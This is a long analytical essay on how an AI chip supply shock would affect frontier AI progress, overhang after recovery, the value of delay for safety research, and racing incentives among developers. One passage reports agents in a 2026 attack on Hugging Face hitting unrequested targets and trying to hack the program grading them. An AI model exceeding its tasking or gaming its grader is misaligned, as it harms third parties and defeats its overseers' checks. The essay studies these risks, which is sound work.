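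Data centres were a separate limit. Training a very large model efficiently required enough accelerators in one place, with the power and cooling to run them. According to Transformer's article, xAI's Colossus was probably the only single site that could handle a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and all of OpenAI's data centres together had only 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024. Chips delivered earlier would have been little use without somewhere to install them. The resale of H100s in early 2024 suggests that some buyers had more chips than they could use.

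Money was also a constraint, though probably a weaker one by 2025. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. OpenAI could have afforded one such run in 2024, but it would have taken a tenth of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research compute that year. Liu also told analysts in July 2023 that cloud companies had fixed capital budgets in the short term and were buying AI chips instead of ordinary server processors. Until those budgets grew, some of any extra supply would have gone unsold.

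Some of the large models that companies did train were disappointing. Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but that the model never showed a large enough improvement across the board. Early users found it weaker than smaller reasoning models at mathematics and coding. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat rival models. More accelerators would have let companies train such models sooner, but would not necessarily have made them better.

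The turn to reasoning models is the most convincing explanation for why the best models stayed small. Epoch estimates that the new training methods allowed developers to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its example, a company could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. A developer with plenty of chips would also have found that saving attractive.

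The shortage may have encouraged this change, since a method that saves compute is worth more when compute is scarce. Epoch also thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Scarcity may therefore have shifted research towards smaller models without slowing it. No public evidence shows how much of the change would have happened without the shortage.

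### Why a cutoff would be different

Accelerator supply grew quickly throughout the shortage, but orders exceeded it. In a chip supply shock, by contrast, output would fall. An AI company in 2023 had more accelerators every quarter, though fewer than it wanted, and could plan larger training runs around deliveries that would arrive late.

If all chip deliveries had stopped at the end of 2023, OpenAI would have been left with 100,000 H100 equivalents, instead of the 1.7 million it had by the end of 2025. It could still have trained a model with ten times GPT-4's compute by using 83% of its chips for about three months, or 42% for six. A model the size of Grok 4 would have needed all of them for more than six months. OpenAI could have kept to the old trend for perhaps another year and a half, with far less compute for its customers and experiments, but could not have continued after that.

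The shortage was also unusually easy to fix. TSMC only had to expand packaging, and it could use processors from fabs with spare capacity. TrendForce, in a forecast reposted by TechPowerUp, expected CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by 150% in 2024 and more than 70% in 2025. Replacing fabs lost in a war over Taiwan would take years, so the quick recovery of 2024 is a poor guide to how fast supply would return.

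The shortage is better evidence of how companies share out scarce chips than of whether scarcity slows frontier AI. The largest buyers got most of the accelerators, and developers made customers wait rather than give up training. Both would probably happen again after a supply shock and would protect frontier research for a while. But in 2023 companies had to make these choices for only about a year, and more chips kept arriving.

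### The shortage of 2026

Accelerators were scarce again in 2026, and this time shortages affected many more parts of the supply chain. In June, Wei, TSMC's chair and chief executive, said that customers wanted more than the company could supply and that restrictions were "everywhere". Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026) reports that TSMC could not get enough equipment for making advanced chips because the toolmakers were themselves short of components. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan AI firms warn of new supply chain bottlenecks amid demand boom* (2026) adds that suppliers were running into limits in memory and advanced packaging.

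The memory shortage extended well beyond the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators. Wei expected PC makers to cope by using fewer memory chips and lowering their computers' specifications. AI companies could outbid these buyers, so other products absorbed much of the shortage. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) nevertheless warned in January that scarce and expensive memory could slow AI development.

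The supply of accelerators still grew fast. By Nvidia's figures, its data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 110% in a year, after rising 66% the year before. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, but Epoch AI's measure of the computing power sold each quarter was also still growing 2.5-fold a year in November.

The leading developers probably did better than the market as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that large AI companies will keep expanding their compute in the near term by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, even when shortages delay components. OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this in 2026, which left fewer chips for everyone else.

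Measured capabilities showed no sign of slowing. The best score on Epoch's index was still rising by 14 points a year in November 2026, and METR's time horizons were doubling about twice as fast as on the older trend.

Even so, the shortage could have made progress slower than it would otherwise have been. AI systems were doing much more of the research in 2026 than in 2023, and their help could have hidden the shortage's effect. Training compute would be a more direct test, but the leading companies no longer publish enough about it. If they disclosed how many experiments and training runs they had postponed for lack of accelerators, outsiders could estimate the effect without guessing how fast AI would have improved with plenty of chips.

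## What would happen when chips became available again?

A delay caused by a chip supply shock might not last. When factories reopened, AI companies would buy every accelerator they could get, and they would have better algorithms than when the shortage began. Capabilities might then jump, make up part of the delay, or resume their old pace without catching up. Critics of deliberate pauses have often warned of such a jump.

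### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential that would let capabilities rise quickly once a restriction ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the idea's role in a 2023 debate about pausing AI. Chips would keep improving during a six-month ban on training larger models. When the ban ended, companies would all start training on the better hardware at once, and capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually. Gradual progress seems safer because researchers can find and fix problems in weaker models first.

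Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, applied the argument to longer pauses. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Belrose thought lifting the pause in stages would only partly help, because the hardware companies could legally use would still improve faster than without a pause.

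Some estimates of the jump are much larger. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in 2023, calculated that a three-year pause could allow a 32,000-fold increase: 64-fold from better chips, 64-fold from better algorithms and eightfold from higher spending. The chip figure assumes fourfold improvement every year. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.35-fold a year, chips would improve only 2.5-fold, and the total increase would be about 1,300-fold.

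Current proposals for slowing AI still address this concern. Forethought calls the compute and software that would pile up under a long agreement "dry tinder", because if the agreement broke down, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a remedy in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres the other had added since it began. To make this possible, the data centres would have kill switches or be located in third countries. *The scramble*, a 2026 research agenda on pacing, lists as an open question whether stockpiled chips would create a dangerous overhang.

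### Two conditions for a jump

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been and either the restriction ends suddenly or companies find a way around it.

AI Impacts describes two simple models of catching up. In one, developers return to an underlying curve of progress as soon as they can. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause leaves AI a year behind for good. AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two. Full catch-up is unlikely partly because developers learn from each training run, so a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if the company had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment and talent, which help produce more progress, and a pause would weaken these effects.

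History offers little support for full catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by a return to trend. The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engines kept improving. Jet-powered cars closed most of the gap within two years of their first record in 1963, but did not quite reach the old trend. Even this case is a poor guide to a chip shortage, because the war held back cars but not engines, whereas a shortage would cut off AI's most important input.

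*Against argument from overhang risk* argues that capabilities probably would not spike after a pause, because a pause would reduce demand for everything AI needs, including chip research, new factories and trained staff. But its author would be "much less surprised" by a spike if only one input, such as hardware production, had been held back. This is a reason to expect a different result from a chip supply shock, which comes close to that case because companies would still want accelerators and would pay more for them than before.

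AI Impacts also says that overhang clearly doesn't apply to policies that raise the cost of compute. A supply shock would raise that cost too, but the cost could fall quickly when the shock ended. *Cruxes for overhang* sets aside sudden falls in the price of compute, so it does not settle what would happen after a shortage.

### What would accumulate during a shortage?

When a chip supply shock ended, developers would own about as many accelerators as when it began, and would already be using them as fully as they could. A training cap, by contrast, would leave them with more accelerators than they had been allowed to use for a large run.

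A shortage of memory or packaging would be an exception, because processors that TSMC had stored could be made into accelerators once supply recovered. But memory and packaging suppliers already have little spare capacity, so a year's worth of stored processors could take years to reach data centres.

Algorithms would keep improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The frozen-compute formula predicts slower progress, but it still gives roughly a fivefold improvement in two to three years.

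Chip designs would also improve. Engineers could develop the next generation on computers, but they would need working fabs to test it. The first chips made after a long closure might therefore use an old design, or a new one with poor yields.

AI companies would also have unspent money and half-empty data centres. The empty space would save construction time, but neither space nor money could make factories produce more chips in the first few months. If every developer had cash and space waiting, they would mostly bid up the price of the same accelerators.

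### How large would the jump be?

Suppose algorithms improve fivefold during a freeze, and the installed base of chips then doubles within a year. Effective compute would then be ten times what it was when the freeze began. On a logarithmic scale, 70% of that increase (ln 5 ÷ ln 10) would have happened before any new chips arrived. The installed base would roughly double in a year if factories restarted at the rate they were running when they stopped. If the stock had been tripling every year, its continuous growth rate would have been ln 3, or about 1.1, so a stock of 100 accelerators would have been growing by about 110 a year when production stopped.

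Most of the tenfold increase would already have happened by the end of the freeze, because developers would have kept training new models and using better algorithms as they found them. If the best model at that point already had the full fivefold gain from those algorithms, the new chips would add only a factor of two. If it had only half that gain, a factor of 2.5, the next model could improve fourfold.

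Even after the doubling, a company's largest training run might be only slightly bigger than during the freeze. In the earlier estimate for the end of 2026, OpenAI's largest run used two million of its seven million H100 equivalents. Suppose it raised this to 3.5 million during the freeze by cutting service to customers. If its total then doubled to 14 million and it went back to using two-sevenths for its largest run, that run would use four million, only 14% more than during the freeze.

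Under earlier trends, growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms together raised effective compute about 17-fold a year (4.8 × 3.5). A tenfold rise over the whole freeze and the year after it would be less than one year's growth at that rate.

The shortage would have delayed some improvements, because certain methods work best in very large training runs and researchers would have ideas they had lacked the chips to test. Companies could also offer long reasoning and teams of agents to many more customers, so the use of AI could jump more than the capabilities of the best models.

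More companies might also be able to build models as good as the best ones from before the shortage. Carlsmith (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026) calculates that if better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in just over two years. In a shortage, the leader would keep improving its models, and Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if researchers have less compute for experiments. But once chips were available again, smaller companies could use the better algorithms to quickly surpass the leader's pre-shortage models.

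### A pause and a freeze compared

The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) can be used to compare recoveries. It covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In it, research speeds up as AI improves and as compute grows, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Compute doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months if there are no interruptions.

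The table shows the results of Gan's equations for a 12-month interruption at the start of that period. The last two columns compare how long the rest of the period takes with how long the same progress would normally take.

| First 12 months | Compute afterwards | Total time (months) | Time after the interruption | Normal time for the same progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development pauses, but chips keep arriving | On its old path | 23.2 | 11.2 | 18 |
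| Development pauses, and no chips arrive | A year behind | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Development continues without new chips | A year behind | 25.1 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| Development continues without new chips | Back on its old path at once | 19.8 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The pause with chips still arriving produces a clear overhang. Developers restart with four times the compute and take 11 months to make progress that normally takes 18. A year without chips delays the end of the period by seven months, compared with five for the pause, but progress afterwards is slower than normal because compute is still a year behind. If all the missing chips appeared on the day the shortage ended, developers would move only slightly faster than normal, because they would have been doing research throughout the shortage.

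Gan's inputs are assumptions. One is that compute quadruples every year, which is faster than the world's stock of accelerators has been growing. Slower growth would shrink both the overhang from a pause and the lag from a freeze, but the contrast between them does not depend on the exact rate.

The length of the interruption also has different effects in the two cases. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower would need 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start of an agreement, but only 5.7 months after two years of compute growth. If the stock of chips were frozen, the follower's catch-up time in that model would not shrink in this way.

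### Sudden and slow recoveries

Supply is most likely to return suddenly if a blockade ends with the fabs intact. Chips finished but not shipped would arrive first, and companies would install new accelerators in data centres they had built during the blockade.

Developers would probably catch up only partially. To return to their earlier compute growth path, they would need factories to make the missing chips in addition to their normal output. If the stock of compute normally triples every year and loses one year of growth to a blockade, it would have to grow 4.3-fold a year to make up the loss over the next three years. If growth had already slowed to 50% a year, it would have to reach 72%, which is more plausible. Chipmakers with fully booked fabs could not support either rate immediately, though fabs and tools built elsewhere during the blockade would help.

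Algorithms would follow the same pattern. In the frozen-compute formula with β and λ both 1, the yearly growth rate of algorithms falls to about a fifth of its old value after three years. If experiment compute then grew again at its old rate, algorithmic growth would take about a year to reach half its former rate. Algorithms would catch up fully only if experiment compute returned to its old path. AI Impacts' two models therefore describe different recoveries in chip supply, one in which the missing chips are eventually made and developers return to the old curve, and one in which the chips are never made and developers stay behind it.

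If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, chip supply would recover gradually over several years. Companies would use each new batch of accelerators as it arrived, with the algorithms they had by then. The restriction would not end on a single date, so AI Impacts' first condition would not be met. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would grow at their old rate once compute did, but they would remain years behind where they would have been without the shock.

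A sudden jump is still possible during or after either kind of shortage if AI becomes able to improve itself on existing chips. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the hardware used to train a powerful model can run large numbers of copies of it once training ends. New factories would make such a jump larger, but it could happen before they open.

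### Would later chip supply be larger or smaller?

A shock could also change how much governments and companies invest in chips for years afterwards. The shortage that began in 2020 was one reason the US Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, which offered tens of billions of dollars for American chip factories. A blockade would give governments a much stronger reason to pay for factories outside Taiwan, even if their chips cost more.

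If Taiwan's fabs survived, the world could end up with more capacity than it would otherwise have had. Suppose Taiwan makes 90% of AI accelerators and subsidised fabs elsewhere eventually add half as much output as Taiwan's. World output would then be 45% higher. That equals about four months of growth if the stock triples every year (ln 1.45 ÷ ln 3). If the stock grows by 50% a year, it equals 11 months, which would recover most of a year lost to a blockade.

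The extra fabs might not add much capacity, because an EUV machine installed in Arizona or Japan is one that TSMC cannot install in Taiwan. Until ASML and its suppliers expanded, subsidies would mainly move production, making the chip supply more robust but not much larger. Memory and packaging would have to expand too.

Investment could fall instead. A company that had borrowed to build data centres would still owe the money if no chips arrived. A shortage would also lengthen the pauses that Epoch AI expects investors to take between large projects. Cancelled projects would be slow to restart. *The AI cost stack*, an investor's blog post, reports waits of almost three years for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, and says that two of the main gas turbine makers have sold out through 2029. A developer that gave up its place in these queues could have chips again before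 it had the power to run them.

According to the same post, long manufacturing delays cause suppliers to overreact. After a shortage, buyers might order more chips than they needed and manufacturers might build too many fabs. If prices then collapsed, investment would fall again. This would produce a late surge in compute followed by slower growth.

AI Impacts suggests that bans can drive away investors and, more slowly, skilled workers by making a technology seem to have no future. A chip shortage would not have that effect by itself, because high accelerator prices would show that demand was still strong. Owners of existing chips would earn more from them, so the largest cloud companies would have both the money and a reason to invest.

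A short blockade would therefore probably leave chip supply more robust and, after several years, somewhat larger. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, the same subsidies would first have to go toward replacing the lost capacity. Supply would be spread over more countries, but it would probably stay below where it would otherwise have been for years after the first replacement fabs opened.

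## Would the extra time help safety work?

Even if AI developers partly caught up after a shortage, dangerous capabilities would probably still arrive later than without one. Supporters of a pause want a delay so that people have time to make AI safer. A chip supply shock might provide some of that time, but nobody would have planned how to use it, and it might come when extra time would do little good.

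The basic argument for delay is that safety progress takes time. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but does not write on its behalf, argues that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage won't end in disaster. AI systems may eventually do most alignment research, but they would need time too. Alignment is only part of the work. Developers have to protect model weights from theft, evaluators have to design better tests, and legislatures need months to pass a law however fast models improve. In Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that delay would also give society as a whole longer to prepare for superintelligence.

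Delay could also lead to deaths, because safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future at about 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence eliminated both risks, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

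Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 20%, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. The first year removes 2 percentage points and the tenth removes about 0.8. Delay would then be worthwhile for about ten years if the aim is to save the lives of people alive today, and for almost 30 if the aim is to protect humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Carlsmith discusses, considers only people alive today and puts their risk of death at 2.5% a year. He concludes that they would benefit from a delay of a few years at most.

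The cause of the delay matters in this calculation because waiting is riskier when the world is more dangerous. If a war over Taiwan raised the risk of another catastrophe that superintelligence could have prevented, such as a nuclear exchange, to 2% a year, that risk would cancel most or all of the benefit of even the first year of delay in the example.

### Can researchers learn enough from existing models?

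Opponents of the pause proposed in 2023 argued that it would hold back alignment research too. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so alignment researchers try a method, see how the model behaves and correct it. The opponents said researchers would soon stop learning much if they could test only GPT-4 and weaker models, because developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well. They also pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and relied mostly on theory. The opponents thought very little of that theory turned out to be useful and some of it misled the field.

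Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks this has changed, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

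In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Researchers can investigate why this happened and test ways of preventing it without a stronger model. The models of 2026 are therefore much better research subjects than GPT-4 was, and anyone who kept access to them could keep learning from them during a shortage.

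However, what researchers learned from today's models might not apply to much stronger ones. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives several reasons why AI could become less aligned as it approaches superintelligence. It would act more independently, get better at hiding its plans, meet more situations unlike those in its training, and be clever enough to draw strange conclusions from what it had learned. Researchers could use today's models to prepare for some of these problems, but they could not be sure a solution worked until they had tried it on models closer to superintelligence.

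This objection is weaker for a chip supply shock than for a strict training cap, because developers could keep improving their models during a shock. Safety researchers would still get new models to study, and would have more time to examine each one before the next arrived.

### When is extra time worth most?

Suppose dangerous capabilities would have appeared in 2030, but a delay moves them to 2032. Models might stay at their 2027 level for two extra years and then improve at the usual speed. Or they might reach their 2029 level on schedule and then take three years, instead of one, to become dangerous. Researchers would have three years to work with nearly dangerous models in the second case, but only one in the first.

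Many people who write about slowing AI think time with models that are close to dangerous is more useful than time with weaker ones, for several reasons. Nearly dangerous models would fail in ways that look more like the failures that matter, and they could do more of the safety research. A developer would have a particular system to make safe, and could hold it back while applying a slow or expensive precaution. Governments might also be easier to convince once they could see the danger in a working model.

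An earlier pause would still be useful, because governments need years to write laws and set up inspections, and new safety researchers take time to train. Carlsmith also mentions the argument that AI may make biological weapons easier to build, so a later pause would take place in a more dangerous world. The first few years of any delay are probably worth more than later ones, because researchers can start with the easiest useful work.

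An early slowdown can do harm if it ends too soon. If new chips or stored-up research ideas then let developers make up some of the lost time, they would pass through the last stage before dangerous AI faster than they would have without the slowdown. Powerful AI would still arrive later, but researchers would have less time to study the models they could learn the most from.

### A shock in 2027 or in 2030

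The value of a chip supply shock therefore depends on how close AI is to dangerous capabilities when the shock begins. The table uses the full automation of AI research as a rough marker for nearly dangerous models, and assumes that the shortage lasts several years. It compares Lifland and colleagues' forecast of full automation in 2027 with a date of around 2030, which is towards the late end of what Naam's figures imply.

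| | AI research automated in 2027 | AI research automated around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shock in early 2027** | A few extra months at most before automation, but perhaps a year or more between automation and superintelligence | One to three extra years, mostly with models well short of dangerous |
| **Shock in early 2030** | Probably little, because superintelligence may already exist | Extra time mostly with nearly dangerous models |

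If the shorter forecast is right, a shock in early 2027 would be well timed, because it could slow the stage when AI systems are doing the research that leads to superintelligence. It would come too late to delay the first dangerous systems by much. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over computers across the internet. Developers would already have most of the chips they needed to build such agents.

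In the AI Futures Project's spring run with a 2029 freeze, nearly three-quarters of the delay to superintelligence came after AI could do all of a company's coding. That share is only illustrative, because compute never resumed growing in that run.

If full automation of AI research is further away, a 2027 shock would come too early to help much. RAND estimates that the world would take until some time between 2029 and 2032 to replace Taiwan's output. After a delay of one to three years, AI research might be approaching full automation just as large numbers of new chips arrived. Safety researchers would have had extra years with models not much better than those of 2026, followed by rapid progress when they most needed more time.

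### Safety teams in a shortage

A planned pause frees resources that a company can give to safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute would release almost half of its accelerators for safety research, monitoring or customers. A chip supply shock would not release any, so if a safety team wanted more compute, its company would have to take it from customers or capabilities research when both were short of it.

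There is some evidence that safety teams do badly when they compete for compute. *The Breaking Point* (2025) describes OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligent systems. Former employees who had worked near the team said that the company often delayed or refused the team's requests for compute. Experiments that should have taken weeks took months, and the team increasingly turned to small ones that could not fully address the problem it was set up to solve. The account relies on unnamed people and does not show whether other research teams waited just as long, so it is a weak precedent. But OpenAI would have stronger commercial reasons to put other work first in a severe shortage, when every accelerator could earn more.

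A shortage would hurt automated alignment research most. Carlsmith argues that any system for restraining AI has to provide this work with enough inference compute and access to sufficiently capable models. After a shock, each agent working on alignment would use chips that could otherwise run an agent writing code or serving a customer. Other safety work needs far fewer chips, so people could still tighten security, study records of how models behaved, run tests on small models and draft laws.

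Companies could also move people to safety work while their experiments waited for chips. But the engineers who know most about training and running large models would be especially valuable in a shortage, because they could get more out of the accelerators the company already had. Managers would have good reason to keep them on that work.

A shock would also leave open what should happen when chips returned. They would return when factories could supply them, whatever safety researchers had found by then. Carlsmith thinks a better system would set safety standards for each new level of capability and include a way to approve development that met them ("green-lighting"), instead of relying on a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before development resumes. Under such a system, researchers would know what they had to demonstrate, and developers would have a reason to help them.

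Governments could use the shortage to build such a system. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies say the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to create them. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. If work on it began early in a shortage of two years or more, governments could require the new accelerators to go into monitored data centres from the start. But they would have to fund and negotiate this during an economic crisis, and possibly a war.

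### What Anthropic did with its delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model gives some idea of what a developer can do with time it has chosen to take. Before the announcement, the company had reassigned dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and security work indefinitely, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Most came from the teams that train and run its models, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

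Other steps affected finished models. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful uses, had improved. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

These figures come from Anthropic, and they describe effort more than results. The company has not shown how much safer the delay will make its next model. The staff transfers, which Anthropic could have made without a delay, may also matter more than the six weeks. A hundred people do less than 12 person-years of work in six weeks, but they would do 100 in a year if they stayed in their new jobs.

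The delay will give safety teams six more weeks before one training run starts, but it will delay dangerous capabilities by much less. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay, while in Lifland's model only two or three days of it remain. A long chip shortage could delay those capabilities by much more, but it would not move any researchers into safety work.

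In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the industry's earlier slowdowns a good first step. But he said companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, and these still seemed to be missing. If developers can neglect such controls during a delay they chose for safety, they could easily neglect them during a chip shortage they were trying to end.

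### A year or two, or many years?

People who want to slow AI disagree about how much time safety work needs. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. In the November essay, he added that the risks could become "very small" if companies and governments made the right choices.

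The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk that far would take many years. Lifland writes that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. This is why the group considers an international deal so important. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for many years by itself and stay ahead. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China, but thinks American companies and their government could take useful steps first.

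Amodei would therefore let training continue now, as long as companies took enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirmed that they had. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

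The two sides disagree about how hard alignment is, and therefore about how much time safety work needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that excellent execution and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but it is unclear whether similar methods would work on AI far more capable than people. Neither side has a measurement that could settle this, so both estimates of the time needed are judgements.

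*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project would use a longer delay. It presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They also make AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

In *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and put them all in data centres that both could inspect. Companies would keep training better models, but only up to a shared capability limit that the governments would raise in stages. Development would pause in the mid-2030s at models about as capable as the best human experts. Developers would keep these models in tightly secured data centres and have them work on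 alignment until people were confident enough to go further, perhaps around 2040. For much of the delay, researchers would therefore have nearly dangerous models to study and to use for alignment research.

The risk that the deal would fail keeps Plan A from lasting longer. Arms control treaties have collapsed or expired within a few years or decades. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might be able to build superintelligence after more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let small, hidden groups train dangerous models. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a pause could last several decades, but thinks that limits on compute could hold for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

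Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, doubt that people are currently clever enough to solve alignment, so they would use a pause to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the technique and the people it enhanced would then have to do the alignment work.

A supply shock would provide little time compared with these requirements. On the more favourable estimates, a shortage lasting several years would delay the automation of AI research by one to three years. That could meet Amodei's requirement if the delay came before AI reached critical capabilities and developers used it to work on alignment. It would be only 10 to 30% of the ten years in Plan A, and reaching 2040 would now probably take an even longer delay because the AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts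 since publishing that plan. For the AI Futures Project, such a shortage would be useful mainly because it would give time to negotiate a deal.

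## Would an unplanned slowdown change the incentives to race?

A chip supply shock would slow all the competitors, but it might not change their reasons for racing. They race because whoever builds very powerful AI first may gain most of the profit or military advantage, while a disaster could hurt everyone. Governments and companies would use a shortage to negotiate only if they wanted to stop racing.

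### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

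Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Real governments might come close to 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

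Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it is also less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

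*s = µ ÷ (e × n)*

Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with µ, the importance of capability, because a team gains less by skimping on precautions when capability matters more. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
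|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team far ahead can be more careful.

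### The same race, later

This model doesn't include dates, so if a shock delayed every team by two years and changed nothing else, they would all choose the same safety levels as before. They would still have the same prize, rivals and distrust after chip supply recovered.

A newer model that includes dates supports the same argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the model used earlier to compare a pause with a chip freeze. That model covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the new version, three companies each divide their compute between capabilities research, safety and customers. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. Only the gaps between arrival dates affect these odds, so they don't change if every company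 arrives a year late.

To show the effect of a shock, the table adds solutions of Gan's equations with no new chips at all during this period.

| | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, compute growing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, compute growing, one common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three companies, no new chips, same research share | 50% | 32 | 63% |
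| Three companies, no new chips, free to respond | 95% | 23 | 77% |
| Two companies, no new chips, free to respond | 59% | 29 | 67% |

In this model, the three companies would react to the shock by putting everything they could into capabilities research. This would recover most of the 14 months they would otherwise lose. They would do it because safety knowledge builds up over time, so after a long slowdown each further month of delay removes less risk, while a month's head start is worth as much as ever. The shock would make catastrophe less likely if the companies did not react, but their reaction would leave the risk slightly higher than without a shock, because they would spend more months running highly capable models.

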